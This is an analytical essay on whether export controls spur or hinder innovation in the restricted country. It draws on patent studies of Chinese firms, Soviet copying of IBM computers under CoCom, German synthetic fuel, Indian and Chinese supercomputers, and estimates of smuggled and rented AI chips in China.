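The studies also count patents differently. Liu and colleagues include utility models, a Chinese category for smaller improvements that is easier to obtain, while Cao and colleagues count only invention patents. This does not fully explain the different results, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. Cao and colleagues judge quality by patents filed in the United States, in Europe or through the international system, but a listed firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file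 these. Part of the 14.0% fall may therefore reflect lost markets rather than worse inventions.

Patents also do not measure capability. A firm may patent a replacement for an imported component that is worse and more expensive than the original. This would count as innovation in all of these studies, even though the firm would be worse off. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

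Government support also makes the results harder to interpret. In Russia after 2014, according to research that Albertson and colleagues review, sanctioned firms imported less but increased their revenue and capital, because the state compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans. Firms that were not under sanctions found it harder to borrow. If Beijing helps firms that the United States restricts, comparing them with unrestricted firms measures the combined effect of the sanctions and the help. Including the help may be right for predicting how China will respond to controls. But the gains of the favoured firms then overstate the gain to the country, because some of the money and engineers would have been useful elsewhere.

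The two patent studies agree about domestic suppliers. Liu and colleagues found more related patents among suppliers of controlled goods. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, but fell in the restricted fields and in the fields that depend on them. One simple explanation, from Acemoglu's model, is that losing foreign competitors gives domestic suppliers a larger market.

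### Do chip controls speed up Chinese AI?

The controls can speed up Chinese AI only if they make chips scarce, the scarcity leads to more or better-aimed research, and this research produces better AI rather than just more patents. The gain must also exceed what the labs lose by having fewer chips.

Chinese labs are short of chips, partly because of export controls and now also because of Beijing's own import policy. Smuggling and renting chips overseas ease the shortage, which reduces the pressure to innovate. If the controls leak badly, they are less likely to have forced Chinese labs to become much more inventive.

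The evidence that scarcity redirects research is fairly good. British inventors turned to Indian cotton, and Chinese importers seem to have done more R&D after 2007. Chinese AI labs have a similar incentive to save compute, and the state has a strong incentive to help them. It is less clear that the labs can do more research in total, because they have fewer chips for experiments.

It is harder to tell whether the research produces better AI. None of these studies measures AI labs under the 2022 controls. DeepSeek is the usual example of success under scarcity, but its achievements alone cannot show what it would have done with more chips.

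The argument is weakest on the size of the gain. Suppose the controls leave a lab with half the compute it would otherwise have had. Its methods must then become twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, just to make up for the loss. Suppose also that efficiency would have doubled every year without the controls, and that the shortage speeds up this progress by 49%, the same as the rise in R&D spending after the 2007 rule. The lab then needs about two years to make up for the lost compute, or almost seven if the controls leave it with only a tenth.

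This example shows how the controls could eventually backfire, but its assumptions favor that result. It assumes that a 49% rise in spending speeds up progress by 49%, and it ignores the loss of compute for experiments. It also holds the relative shortage constant, though the shortage could grow if the lab would have added chips quickly without the controls. If the controls left the lab with half the compute it would otherwise have at first, and a quarter two years later, it would not break even after two years.

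The firm studies also give little reason to expect a net gain within a few years. Importers affected by the 2007 rule patented more but sold slightly less, and firms on the Entity List shrank a great deal. The controls have probably led Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently, but Chinese AI is probably still weaker than it would have been without the controls.

Even a net gain for Chinese labs would not necessarily narrow the gap with the United States. If Chinese labs publish their new methods, American labs can use them on many more chips to improve their own models.

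Some critics add that the controls hurt American chip companies, which lose sales that would have paid for research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study by the think tank CSIS of 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries, found no sign of this. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls raised their R&D spending by 68% over two years, compared with 27% for unaffected companies. But the affected companies also gained the most from the AI boom, so they might have spent even more without the controls.

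The argument that export controls backfire is stronger for Chinese chipmakers than for AI labs. A lab loses an input when it can't buy Nvidia chips, while a domestic chipmaker gains customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Those customers can pay for research and help the chipmaker find faults in its products. The supplier results in both patent studies are consistent with this, although the effects are small. Controls could therefore weaken Chinese AI for years and still leave China with a better chip industry than it would otherwise have had, if its chipmakers can get the equipment they need.

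## Soviet computing under the CoCom embargo

The studies of Chinese firms cover only a few years after a restriction, whereas the Soviet Union and its allies built computers under Western export controls for four decades, through several generations of machines. They lacked finished computers, good components and the equipment to make them, and compensated mainly by using foreign designs and their own engineers. They also bought or smuggled many of the restricted goods, which is leakage rather than substitution.

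### What CoCom restricted

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. It worked by informal consensus and kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods such as computers. Critics complained that enforcement was weak and inconsistent. CoCom had 15 members by 1985, including Japan, and the members dissolved it in March 1994.

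The embargo never covered every computer. Britain sold the Soviet Union an Elliott 802 in 1959, and several Soviet allies later bought small and medium-sized IBM machines legally, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). CoCom restricted computers largely by performance, and it raised the limits as ordinary machines became faster. In the mid-1980s Western governments eased the limits on personal computers. One reason, according to Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*, was that a Soviet agent could buy one in a shop and take it to Moscow. More powerful 32-bit machines, such as the VAX from the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), remained restricted.

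Before 1980 the Soviet Union openly bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips. After Western governments restricted these sales, it still got silicon through middlemen, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

### Machines of Soviet design

The first Soviet computers were close to the best in the West. Engineers began work on the MESM in 1948 and had it running in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC, the first practical computer to keep its program in memory. The BESM-1, finished in 1952, was the fastest computer in Europe at the time.

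The gap between Soviet and American computing then widened. The M-220, one of the main Soviet transistor computers, appeared in late 1964, six years after the first large commercial transistor machine in the United States. Goodman estimates that Soviet factories built about 3,000 of the M-220 and its predecessor, the M-20, over 15 years. IBM built more than 14,000 of its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

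The best Soviet design of the 1960s was the BESM-6, which could perform about a million operations a second. Until 1973 it was at least ten times as fast as any other computer in serial production in the country. It was still much slower than the American CDC 6600 of 1963–64, and its slow memory and unreliable disks, tapes and printers limited its performance further.

Soviet designers built computers mainly for scientific calculation, and the machines were poorly suited to keeping accounts or tracking stock. Printers that could handle letters were scarce until the mid-to-late 1960s. Each type of machine also needed its own programs, so an organisation that moved from a popular Minsk computer to a larger model of another type had to rewrite its software. Users modified their machines to keep them running, so even two computers of the same model might not run the same program.

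### The decision to copy IBM

IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of compatible computers. A program written for a small model would also run on a larger one, so a growing organisation could keep its software. The first Soviet attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and bad at data processing. Factories probably made fewer than 1,000 of them in about seven years.

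Sources differ on when the Soviet leadership decided to follow IBM instead. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five allies. According to Goodman, Moscow announced a new computer family in 1967 as a Soviet project and settled on IBM's design only after talks with its allies. Soviet officials probably favoured IBM's approach from the mid-1960s but did not commit the whole bloc to it until the end of the decade.

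The new family was called the Unified System (ES EVM), or Ryad, the Russian for "series". Its designers copied the instruction set of IBM's System/360 partly so that the new computers could run the programs IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years writing. A common design would also let Soviet ministries and the Warsaw Pact's armies share programs and equipment. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) judged that avoiding risk was an even more important reason than the software, because IBM's design had already succeeded and the previous Soviet family had not.

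Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected to copying the IBM System/360 and wanted to build on the BESM or Minsk machines. National pride was also a reason to prefer a design from within the bloc. Poland wanted to keep its ODRA computers, which followed a British design, and Romania preferred to work with France. East Germany was already copying the System/360 and argued that the bloc should do the same.

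### From IBM's manuals to Soviet machines

The Ryad developers began copying IBM's computers by working from documents. According to the CIA, IBM's published and proprietary technical information helped them more than the IBM machines they acquired and studied. Much of this information was easy to get because thousands of customers around the world had the manuals, and legal owners of IBM computers in the Soviet bloc could join SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs. Soviet agents also smuggled in complete machines, including a System/360 Model 40 that came through Poland.

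The engineers who built the Ryad computers copied what IBM's System/360 did but designed much of the hardware themselves. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. A year later Goodman preferred the term "functional duplication", because Ryad computers used the same instructions as IBM's but had different circuits. He added that nobody anywhere had copied a major computer system down to its components.

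Ryad used Soviet versions of a family of Texas Instruments chips, which Soviet factories could not copy exactly. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but the factories had trouble making the chips. American manufacturers made theirs fast by adding gold to precise spots on the silicon. Soviet plants apparently could not control this step well enough, so engineers instead added a transistor to each circuit to get a similar speed.

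Such changes made IBM's microcode useless. Microcode is the lowest layer of software, and it breaks each instruction into steps timed to suit particular circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so the engineers had to write their own microcode. The CIA suspected that they had first tried to use IBM's in the ES-1020, a small early model, and that this contributed to its failures. The factory in Minsk made only a small batch of the ES-1020 before taking it back for redesign.

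IBM's operating system was easier to reuse, but Western experts judged that adapting it took the bloc about as long as IBM had taken to write it. Young programmers disliked the tedious work of translating someone else's code. The adapted system kept IBM's commands in English, so some operators had to use dictionaries.

The CIA attributed these difficulties to a lack of skills as well as parts. Programmers could learn from documents what IBM's software did, but not as easily how to combine and test such large programs.

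Six countries helped produce the ES computers. The Soviet Union built most of the larger models, and East Germany built the ES-1040. Bulgaria specialised in disk drives and Poland in printers. The basic effort involved 70 to 80 organisations and several hundred thousand people. Compatibility with IBM machines was uneven. An East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed. Hungary's own ES-1010 copied a French computer and was not compatible with IBM's.

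Ryad was still a large improvement on earlier Soviet computers. By 1979 several thousand were in use, and for the first time ordinary Soviet customers could get disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters. The bloc made more than 15,000 Ryad machines over about three decades, while IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

### What espionage supplied

Soviet agencies tried to buy technology legally before they tried to steal it. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology controlled the foreign currency for such purchases and asked the intelligence services for what it could not get openly.

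The Office of the Secretary of Defense released the most detailed account of the theft in September 1985. The CIA probably prepared the report, which lists no author. In a covering letter, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the agency's deputy director for intelligence hinted that the recipient might recognise the style. Many of the figures come from Soviet records, probably the Farewell documents, which a KGB officer with that code name passed to French intelligence in the early 1980s.

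According to the report, Soviet defence industries sent lists of the technology they wanted to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated weapons development. The VPK gave each request a priority and a budget and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. One request from the mid-1970s asked the KGB for technical documents on IBM's System/370, the successor to the System/360. In response to another, the Soviets acquired an American machine for testing memory chips. Soviet engineers copied the machine's design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work.

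The VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year in the early 1980s, and the collectors met about a third of them. It set aside about 500 million roubles a year for purchases, while selected defence industries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980. The full purchasing budget for those five years would have been 2.5 billion roubles, more than the reported savings, but the VPK may not have spent all of it, and the savings cover only some of the material. The military probably valued the time saved more than the money.

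A separate programme run through trading companies imported goods in bulk, using false licences, dummy firms and smuggling. Over about ten years it supplied more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making and testing chips. In one year of the early 1970s, its imports included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating wafers. Traders may also have sent the bloc as many as 100 million finished chips a year. For comparison, East Germany made about 157 million chips in 1989.

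Western police stopped some of these shipments. In 1983, Richard Mueller, a West German trader who at one time had more than 75 companies, tried to send seven large VAX computers to the Soviet Union. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment on the way.

The stolen production equipment seems to have mattered more than the stolen designs. According to the report, the equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years by 1985. The later figure agrees with the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which put the Soviet Union four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five in memory chips. The report was written to argue for tighter controls, which was a reason to emphasise what the Soviet Union gained from Western equipment.

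### How far behind the copies were

From the mid-1970s the bloc also copied smaller computers and single chips. The table gives the dates of some originals and their Soviet or East German counterparts.

| Original | Soviet-bloc counterpart | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360, 1965 | First Ryad generation, 1972 | 7 to 8 |
| IBM System/370, 1970–71 | Second Ryad generation, 1977–79 | 7 to 8 |
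| Intel 8080 processor, 1974 | K580 (Soviet Union), 1978 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 processor, 1975 | K1804 (Soviet Union), 1981 | 6 |
| Zilog Z80 processor, 1976 | U880 (East Germany), 1980 | 4 |
| Intel 80286 processor, 1982 | U80601 (East Germany), 1989 | 7 |
| DEC MicroVAX II computer, 1985 | K 1820 (East Germany), 1990 | 5 |
| One-megabit memory chip, prototypes by late 1984 | U61000 (East Germany), first chips in September 1988 | about 4 |

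The dates when Soviet copies first appeared understate the Soviet lag, because they count one early machine as much as mass production. Soviet copies of DEC's PDP-11 minicomputer appeared about four to five years after the originals, but in 1979 the Soviet Union hoped to build only 1,000 minicomputers of all types a year by 1982. DEC had nearly 100,000 PDP-11s in use by the end of 1981. The CIA estimated that accounting for quantity, quality and price would add about four years to the Soviet lag in mainframes (large general-purpose computers).

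Small volumes also made it harder to improve production. A factory that makes millions of chips quickly learns which steps ruin them and can raise its yield, the share of chips that work. In 1983 non-communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Soviet engineers adapted their designs to what the factories could make. They built many of their microprocessors from several simple chips, even with types of circuit for which Western firms would have used one complex chip. This made the processors easier to manufacture, but larger, more expensive and less reliable.

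Copying a computer was less useful if the copy could not run the original's software. The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers ran DEC's programs without changes. The SM-1 and SM-2 imitated Hewlett-Packard machines but could not run their programs, so the Soviets got a proven design without its software. Access to existing software had been a main reason for copying IBM.

East Germany's one-megabit memory chip is the best-known product of this effort. The research centre ZMD in Dresden made the first ones in September 1988, and officials presented one to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. American and Japanese firms had made prototypes about four years earlier. ZMD's engineers had shown that they could make the chip, but not that a factory could make it cheaply or in large numbers. They still had to revise the design and the manufacturing process before they had a version for production.

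The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to slow as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master harder production steps. The East German dates only partly fit this expectation. The copy of the 80286 took seven years and that of the much simpler Z80 took four, but the copy of the MicroVAX, whose processor was also complex, took five.

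### Embargo, planning or copying

The Soviet lag in computing, measured in years, grew mostly before the bloc began to copy IBM. It was about two years for the MESM, six for transistor computers, and seven or eight for medium-sized computers with integrated circuits, which the Soviet Union first used successfully in 1972–73. It stayed at seven or eight years for both generations of Ryad. The decision to copy therefore cannot explain how the Soviet Union fell behind, though it may have prevented a recovery.

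The strongest evidence that the embargo mattered concerns production equipment. If smuggled machines really halved the Soviet lag in microelectronics, the lack of such machines had been holding the industry back, and tighter enforcement would have kept the lag larger. The embargo also made it harder to get the most powerful computers, which Soviet scientists and the military wanted and domestic factories could not supply.

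In 1985 the CIA attributed the lag in Soviet computing to central planning, secrecy, poor incentives, production quotas, rivalry between ministries, bad customer service, a late start in computer-aided design, and official fears about what citizens might do with computers. Its list did not include export controls. Goodman also puts most of the blame on the Soviet system. He points out that the technical secrets of the transistor spread quickly through the West, and that the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers earlier if it had pressed for them. Soviet travel restrictions kept specialists away from Western colleagues who were free to talk to them.

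Goodman also explains how planning made the products worse. A computer factory's most important target might be the number of central processors it made, with disks and printers a lower priority and repairs lower still. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. A manager who far exceeded a target risked being given a higher one the next year.

In December 1976, the Soviet Union took over a memory factory in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, which it had bought complete, with full documentation, from a Japanese company. The factory could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of capacity. The CIA attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than to the Japanese equipment. The technology was also nearly obsolete, as the Japanese company stopped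 making this kind of memory in 1976.

Differences within the bloc also suggest that the embargo was not the main problem. Bulgaria, which had begun the Ryad project with the weakest computer industry of any participant, produced a large disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced one. East Germany's circuit boards were close to Western standards. CoCom restricted exports to all these countries, though the East Germans had more contact with the West and Bulgaria may have had Soviet help.

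The argument against copying is that the bloc could not start on a new generation of computers until IBM had revealed its own. In 1980 the CIA predicted that the bloc's lag behind the West would grow, and that its computers in the late 1980s would resemble Western models of the early 1970s. This now looks too pessimistic, because by 1984 the bloc was producing the first model of a third Ryad generation, which the CIA believed to be a copy of IBM machines from the late 1970s.

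Soviet computers that did not copy IBM fared no better. The Elbrus-1 borrowed some ideas from the American firm Burroughs but went further, with a design for up to ten processors. Most of those delivered seem to have had only one, possibly because the software could not manage more. In early 1985 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union had no supercomputer comparable to the American Cray-1 of 1976. Supercomputers are harder to build than office machines, so this is an imperfect comparison with the IBM copies. Japanese companies built on IBM's design very successfully, so copying did not have to lead to a permanent lag.

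Central planning and self-imposed isolation probably explain most of the Soviet lag, especially in ordinary office computing. The embargo probably affected chip production and the fastest computers most. Copying IBM seems to have helped more than it harmed, because it gave the bloc far more useful computers than its previous designs had.

The embargo may have hurt users more than the computer industry. Most Western European countries also had trouble competing with American computer firms, even though they faced no embargo. But their banks and factories could buy IBM machines, while Soviet ones usually had to wait for a domestic copy. It is uncertain how much an open market would have helped, because the Soviet Union was short of foreign currency and made poor use of the technology it could already get.

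### Designs without the means to manufacture

Soviet engineers could use a stolen design to see what to build and avoid repeating failed ideas, but they still had to adapt it to local materials and equipment. The CIA estimated that a team would need one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor. Making it well then required pure materials, precise machines and experience with mass production, which a blueprint could not supply. The ES-1060, the largest computer planned for the first Ryad generation, was delayed until the second partly because its fast circuits overheated. The gap in chips narrowed when the bloc acquired production equipment as well as designs, but even a complete factory depended on good local supplies, as the failure in Yerevan showed.

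Software was much easier to steal, because even a novice could copy a program once a disk or tape arrived. But stolen programs still needed enough hardware to run on, as stolen model weights do. According to Goodman, factories in the late 1970s were delivering Ryad computers with little more than half the planned memory, which was one reason the bloc had adapted fewer of IBM's application programs than it had probably hoped.

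## Synthetic fuel in Germany and supercomputers in India and China

Germany in the 1930s and 1940s, India in the 1980s and China in the 2010s each had to replace a single product, so their success is easier to judge than that of the Soviet bloc, which tried to replace a whole computer industry. A replacement can do the original's job at a high cost and still fall behind if the original's makers keep improving it. All three countries found a working replacement, but only China's kept up with the best foreign product, and only by one measure.

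### Petrol from German coal

Germany had plenty of coal but very little oil. Becker (1981), in *The role of synthetic fuel in World War II Germany*, puts German oil consumption in 1938 at 44 million barrels, of which 28 million came from overseas. A naval blockade cut off the overseas supply when war broke out in September 1939.

German chemists had begun work on a substitute long before. Petrol contains much more hydrogen than coal does, so the chemist Friedrich Bergius mixed powdered coal with heavy oil and heated it with hydrogen at about 200 times atmospheric pressure, a process called hydrogenation. He first made it work with natural coal in 1913, according to *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984). The chemical company IG Farben started the first commercial plant, at Leuna, in 1927. In 1933 Leuna was making 100,000 to 120,000 tons of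 petrol a year, but only 25,000 tons of that came directly from coal, according to figures given to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1933). The rest came from tar, crude oil and similar materials.

Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented a second process in 1923. They used steam to break coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passed the gases over a catalyst that combined them into liquid fuel. Stranges explains in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45* that the Fischer–Tropsch process gave good diesel and lubricating oil but poor petrol. The government favoured hydrogenation because it gave petrol that aircraft could use.

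In 1936 the Nazi leadership announced that Germany would be fully independent of foreign fuel within 18 months (Krammer 1978, *Fueling the Third Reich*). Shortages of steel and labour soon made that impossible. Synthetic fuel output still grew quickly, from 10 million barrels in 1938 to 36 million in 1943, just over half of Germany's oil supply. Hydrogenation produced about eight times as much as Fischer–Tropsch that year. This peak came 30 years after Bergius's first experiment with coal.

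Synthetic fuel filled only part of the gap. Romania, which the blockade did not reach, sent 13 million barrels of oil in 1941. The government cut civilian petrol use from about 200,000 tons a month before the war to less than 24,000 tons a month in 1944. Drivers converted vehicles to burn wood, coal or gas, which according to Becker saved 8.2 million barrels in 1943, nearly a quarter as much as the synthetic plants produced. At least fifty Tiger tanks ran on these fuels by 1944.

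### What the fuel cost and how good it was

Krammer describes imported oil as several times cheaper than synthetic oil. After the war, British officials questioned Heinrich Bütefisch, a director of IG Farben, for the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee's *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany* (1946). Bütefisch, who did not have his files, estimated that fuel cost 24 to 25 pfennigs a kilogram to make by hydrogenation and 32 by Fischer–Tropsch.

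No company would have built the plants at world prices, so the state protected them. According to a Nuremberg trial text in the Mazal Library, it signed a contract with IG Farben in December 1933. Under the terms described in *Treibstoff der Systeme*, the state guaranteed IG Farben 18.5 pfennigs a litre, or about 25 pfennigs a kilogram, which was close to Bütefisch's estimate of the cost. The state paid the difference if the market price was lower, and IG Farben paid the surplus to the state if it was higher. By December 1936 the duty on imported petrol was 271 Reichsmarks a ton, or 27 pfennigs a kilogram, which was more than Bütefisch's estimate of the full cost of making petrol from coal.

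Synthetic fuel was good enough for cars and trucks, but aircraft needed fuel with a high octane number, which lets an engine compress the fuel further without knocking and so produce more power. Hydrogenation produced petrol of 60 to 72 octane, which a lead additive could raise to 87. In 1935 American refiners learned to make 100-octane fuel in large quantities, and by 1939 the American and British air forces were using it. Becker credits the better fuel with making aircraft 15% faster and letting them fly 10,000 feet higher, and concludes that the German air force never had fuel as good.

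Bütefisch remembered this differently and said that blending in iso-octane, a high-octane component, had given German fuel octane numbers of 102 to 104. But iso-octane cost 80 to 90 pfennigs a kilogram, more than three times as much as ordinary synthetic petrol, and output never exceeded 60,000 tons a year. In April 1944 the synthetic plants were making aviation petrol at a rate of about 2.1 million tons a year. Germany could probably match the best Allied fuel in small amounts but not in the quantities its air force needed.

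This was partly the Luftwaffe's fault, because it did not insist on high-octane fuel until the end of 1938. German firms also depended on foreign technology for the fuel they did make. They licensed the lead additive from its American owners in 1935, and IG Farben acknowledged in 1944 that it could produce the additive only because Americans had set up the plants shortly before the war.

### A few large targets

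Hydrogenation needed huge plants full of high-pressure equipment, and a few of them made all of Germany's aviation petrol. In the summer of 1943, Field Marshal Erhard Milch called them "our most vulnerable spots".

American bombers began attacking the plants on 12 May 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) gives their monthly output as 310,000 tons before the raids, 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs and new underground plants. Crews had the Leuna plant partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but bombers attacked it 21 more times, and it averaged 9% of its capacity for the rest of the war.

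German aircraft and ball-bearing makers had recovered from similar raids by spreading production over many small sites, but engineers could not easily split up a hydrogenation plant. Other industries relied on the same sites. Output of synthetic nitrogen, which is essential for explosives, fell from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000 by the end of 1944, and munitions workers began filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

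Historians disagree about how much the damage to the plants mattered. Krammer cites post-war estimates that bombing destroyed only 13% of productive capacity, and blames the fuel shortage on the collapse of transport. Bütefisch said that damage to the plants was far more important. Parramore (2012), in *The Combined Bomber Offensive’s Destruction of Germany’s Refined-Fuels Industry*, also attributes the shortage to the raids on the plants, and notes that most of the plants stood next to coal fields. The dates favour Bütefisch and Parramore, because output had already collapsed by September 1944 and the heaviest attacks on German railways came later that autumn. The 13% figure is compatible with this, because a plant under constant repair makes no fuel even if it has lost little of its capacity on paper.

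Few plants went back to making fuel from coal after the war. The Allies banned the practice in 1945. By the time West Germany could resume it in 1951, three of the surviving plants were processing crude oil instead, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*. Making fuel from coal had been worth its cost only while Germany could not count on foreign oil.

### India's alternative to a Cray

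In the mid-1980s the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors. The US government refused to allow the sale because it feared that India might use the machine to design nuclear weapons or missiles. It did let India buy a less powerful single-processor model, the X-MP/14, but only for weather forecasting.

In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune and gave it three years and about 375 million rupees, then less than $30 million, to build a computer capable of a billion arithmetic operations a second (one gigaflop). C-DAC could not make a processor as fast as Cray's, so it connected many cheap transputers, British chips with built-in links for passing data to neighbouring chips. The first PARAM 8000, finished on schedule in 1991, had 64 transputers, and a version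 with 256 had a theoretical peak of about one gigaflop.

In theory, this was more than twice the speed of the X-MP/24, whose two processors could each perform a little over 200 million operations a second. But the PARAM seems to have sustained only 100 to 200 million operations a second on real programs. A parallel computer reaches its peak speed only if programmers can divide a problem into equal parts that rarely need to exchange data, and much scientific software of the time assumed a single fast processor. For many users, the PARAM was probably no faster than the Cray that India had been denied, and harder to program.

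The PARAM was still useful. C-DAC supplied it to Indian universities and laboratories for problems such as fluid flow and seismic data analysis, and sold a few abroad. The three-year budget was probably more than the price of one X-MP, but it also paid for a new institute and a design that C-DAC could build again. India's weather centre was still running its main global forecasts on a Cray in the mid-1990s.

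C-DAC did not catch up with the fastest supercomputers. In 1991, the year of the PARAM 8000, Cray introduced the C90, with a peak of 16 gigaflops. The PARAM 10000 of 1998 reached about 100 gigaflops using processors from the American company Sun, but an American machine had passed 1,000 gigaflops more than a year earlier. India had replaced Cray's design with its own engineering but still imported the chips, so its progress depended on what foreign chipmakers would sell.

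### China after the 2015 refusal

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added four Chinese institutions to its Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the centre in Guangzhou that housed NUDT's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. The department believed that the Tianhe machines were contributing to work on nuclear weapons. It also refused Intel a licence to supply the chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

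In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, a machine almost three times as fast, built with Chinese processors. The project was already under way when the ban was imposed 16 months earlier, because that is too short a time to design a new processor and build a supercomputer around it. TaihuLight came from a different group, whose centre in Wuxi was not on the 2015 list, and an earlier chip from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The ban may still have strengthened support for domestic chips.

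The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better measure of how long the replacement took. NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Intel chips that did most of the arithmetic, and kept the Intel general-purpose processors it already had. Losing access to Intel's accelerators delayed the upgrade by two to three years, from a planned 2015 to around the end of 2017. The upgraded machine reached 61.4 petaflops (million billion operations a second) on Linpack, the standard supercomputer test, up from 33.9.

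TaihuLight scored 93.0 petaflops on Linpack, out of a theoretical peak of 125.4. It had 40,960 SW26010 processors with 260 cores each, and used less electricity than Tianhe-2. Its reported cost of 1.8 billion yuan (about $270 million) was also lower, though this probably leaves out much of the earlier spending on the processor family. The American-Israeli company Mellanox supplied chips for its network, so the machine was not wholly Chinese.

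Linpack measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations, a task that needs a lot of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. Many simulations need much less arithmetic per number, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor. In *Report on the Sunway TaihuLight System* (2016), Jack Dongarra, one of Linpack's creators, calculated that an SW26010 could do about 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. Intel's newest comparable chip could do about seven, so the Chinese chip would more often be idle while waiting for data. A second test, HPCG, is more like these simulations. The table shows each machine's best score in petaflops.

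| Machine | First year | Linpack | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer (Japan) | 2011 | 10.5 | 0.60 |
| Tianhe-2 (China, Intel chips) | 2013 | 33.9 | 0.58 |
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 2016 | 93.0 | 0.48 |
| Summit (United States) | 2018 | 148.6 | 2.93 |

TaihuLight was nine times as fast as the K computer on Linpack but slower on HPCG, although the Japanese machine was five years older.

TaihuLight was also hard to program. Most processors automatically keep recently used data in fast nearby memory, but TaihuLight's programmers had to manage a 64-kilobyte store on each computing core themselves. When Haohuan Fu and colleagues (2016) moved an American climate model to the machine, the code at first used only the few management cores. After they restructured it for the computing cores, some parts ran up to 22 times faster. Enough of this work could produce excellent results. A Chinese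 team won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputing applications, with an atmospheric simulation on the machine. It ran at about eight petaflops, a record-class speed that was about 6% of the machine's theoretical peak.

TaihuLight led the world ranking for two years, until Summit overtook it in June 2018. A successor from the same group reportedly passed 1,000 petaflops on Linpack in 2021, about a year before the first American machine officially did so, but the successor's operators did not submit a score to the ranking. China therefore matched the frontier in arithmetic speed without Intel's newest chips. A state that wants a single record machine can buy tens of thousands of processors and pay experts to rewrite important programs for them, but this would be much harder for a company that sells computing to thousands of customers, each with their own software.

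## Smuggled chips and rented overseas data centres

Chinese AI models are harder to interpret as evidence of substitution than a supercomputer built with Chinese processors, because a lab may have trained its model on restricted American chips smuggled into China or rented from a data centre abroad. If so, part of the model's success comes from those chips, and anyone who credits all of it to clever engineering will overestimate how well other inputs can replace chips.

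Leakage does not change the estimated gap in training compute between Chinese and American models, because analysts usually estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data, regardless of where the chips are. But leakage helps explain how Chinese labs got enough compute for their training runs and the experiments behind them, and their progress might slow if the United States stopped it.

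### China's compute by source

The most complete count of China's compute is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zakaria converted different chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e up to about the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | H100e | Range | Share | Kind |
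|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | Permitted supply |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% | Leakage |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | Mostly substitution |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | Leakage |

By these figures, smuggling and renting supplied about half of China's compute. An analyst who counted only legal imports and domestic chips would think Chinese labs achieved twice as much with each chip as they really did.

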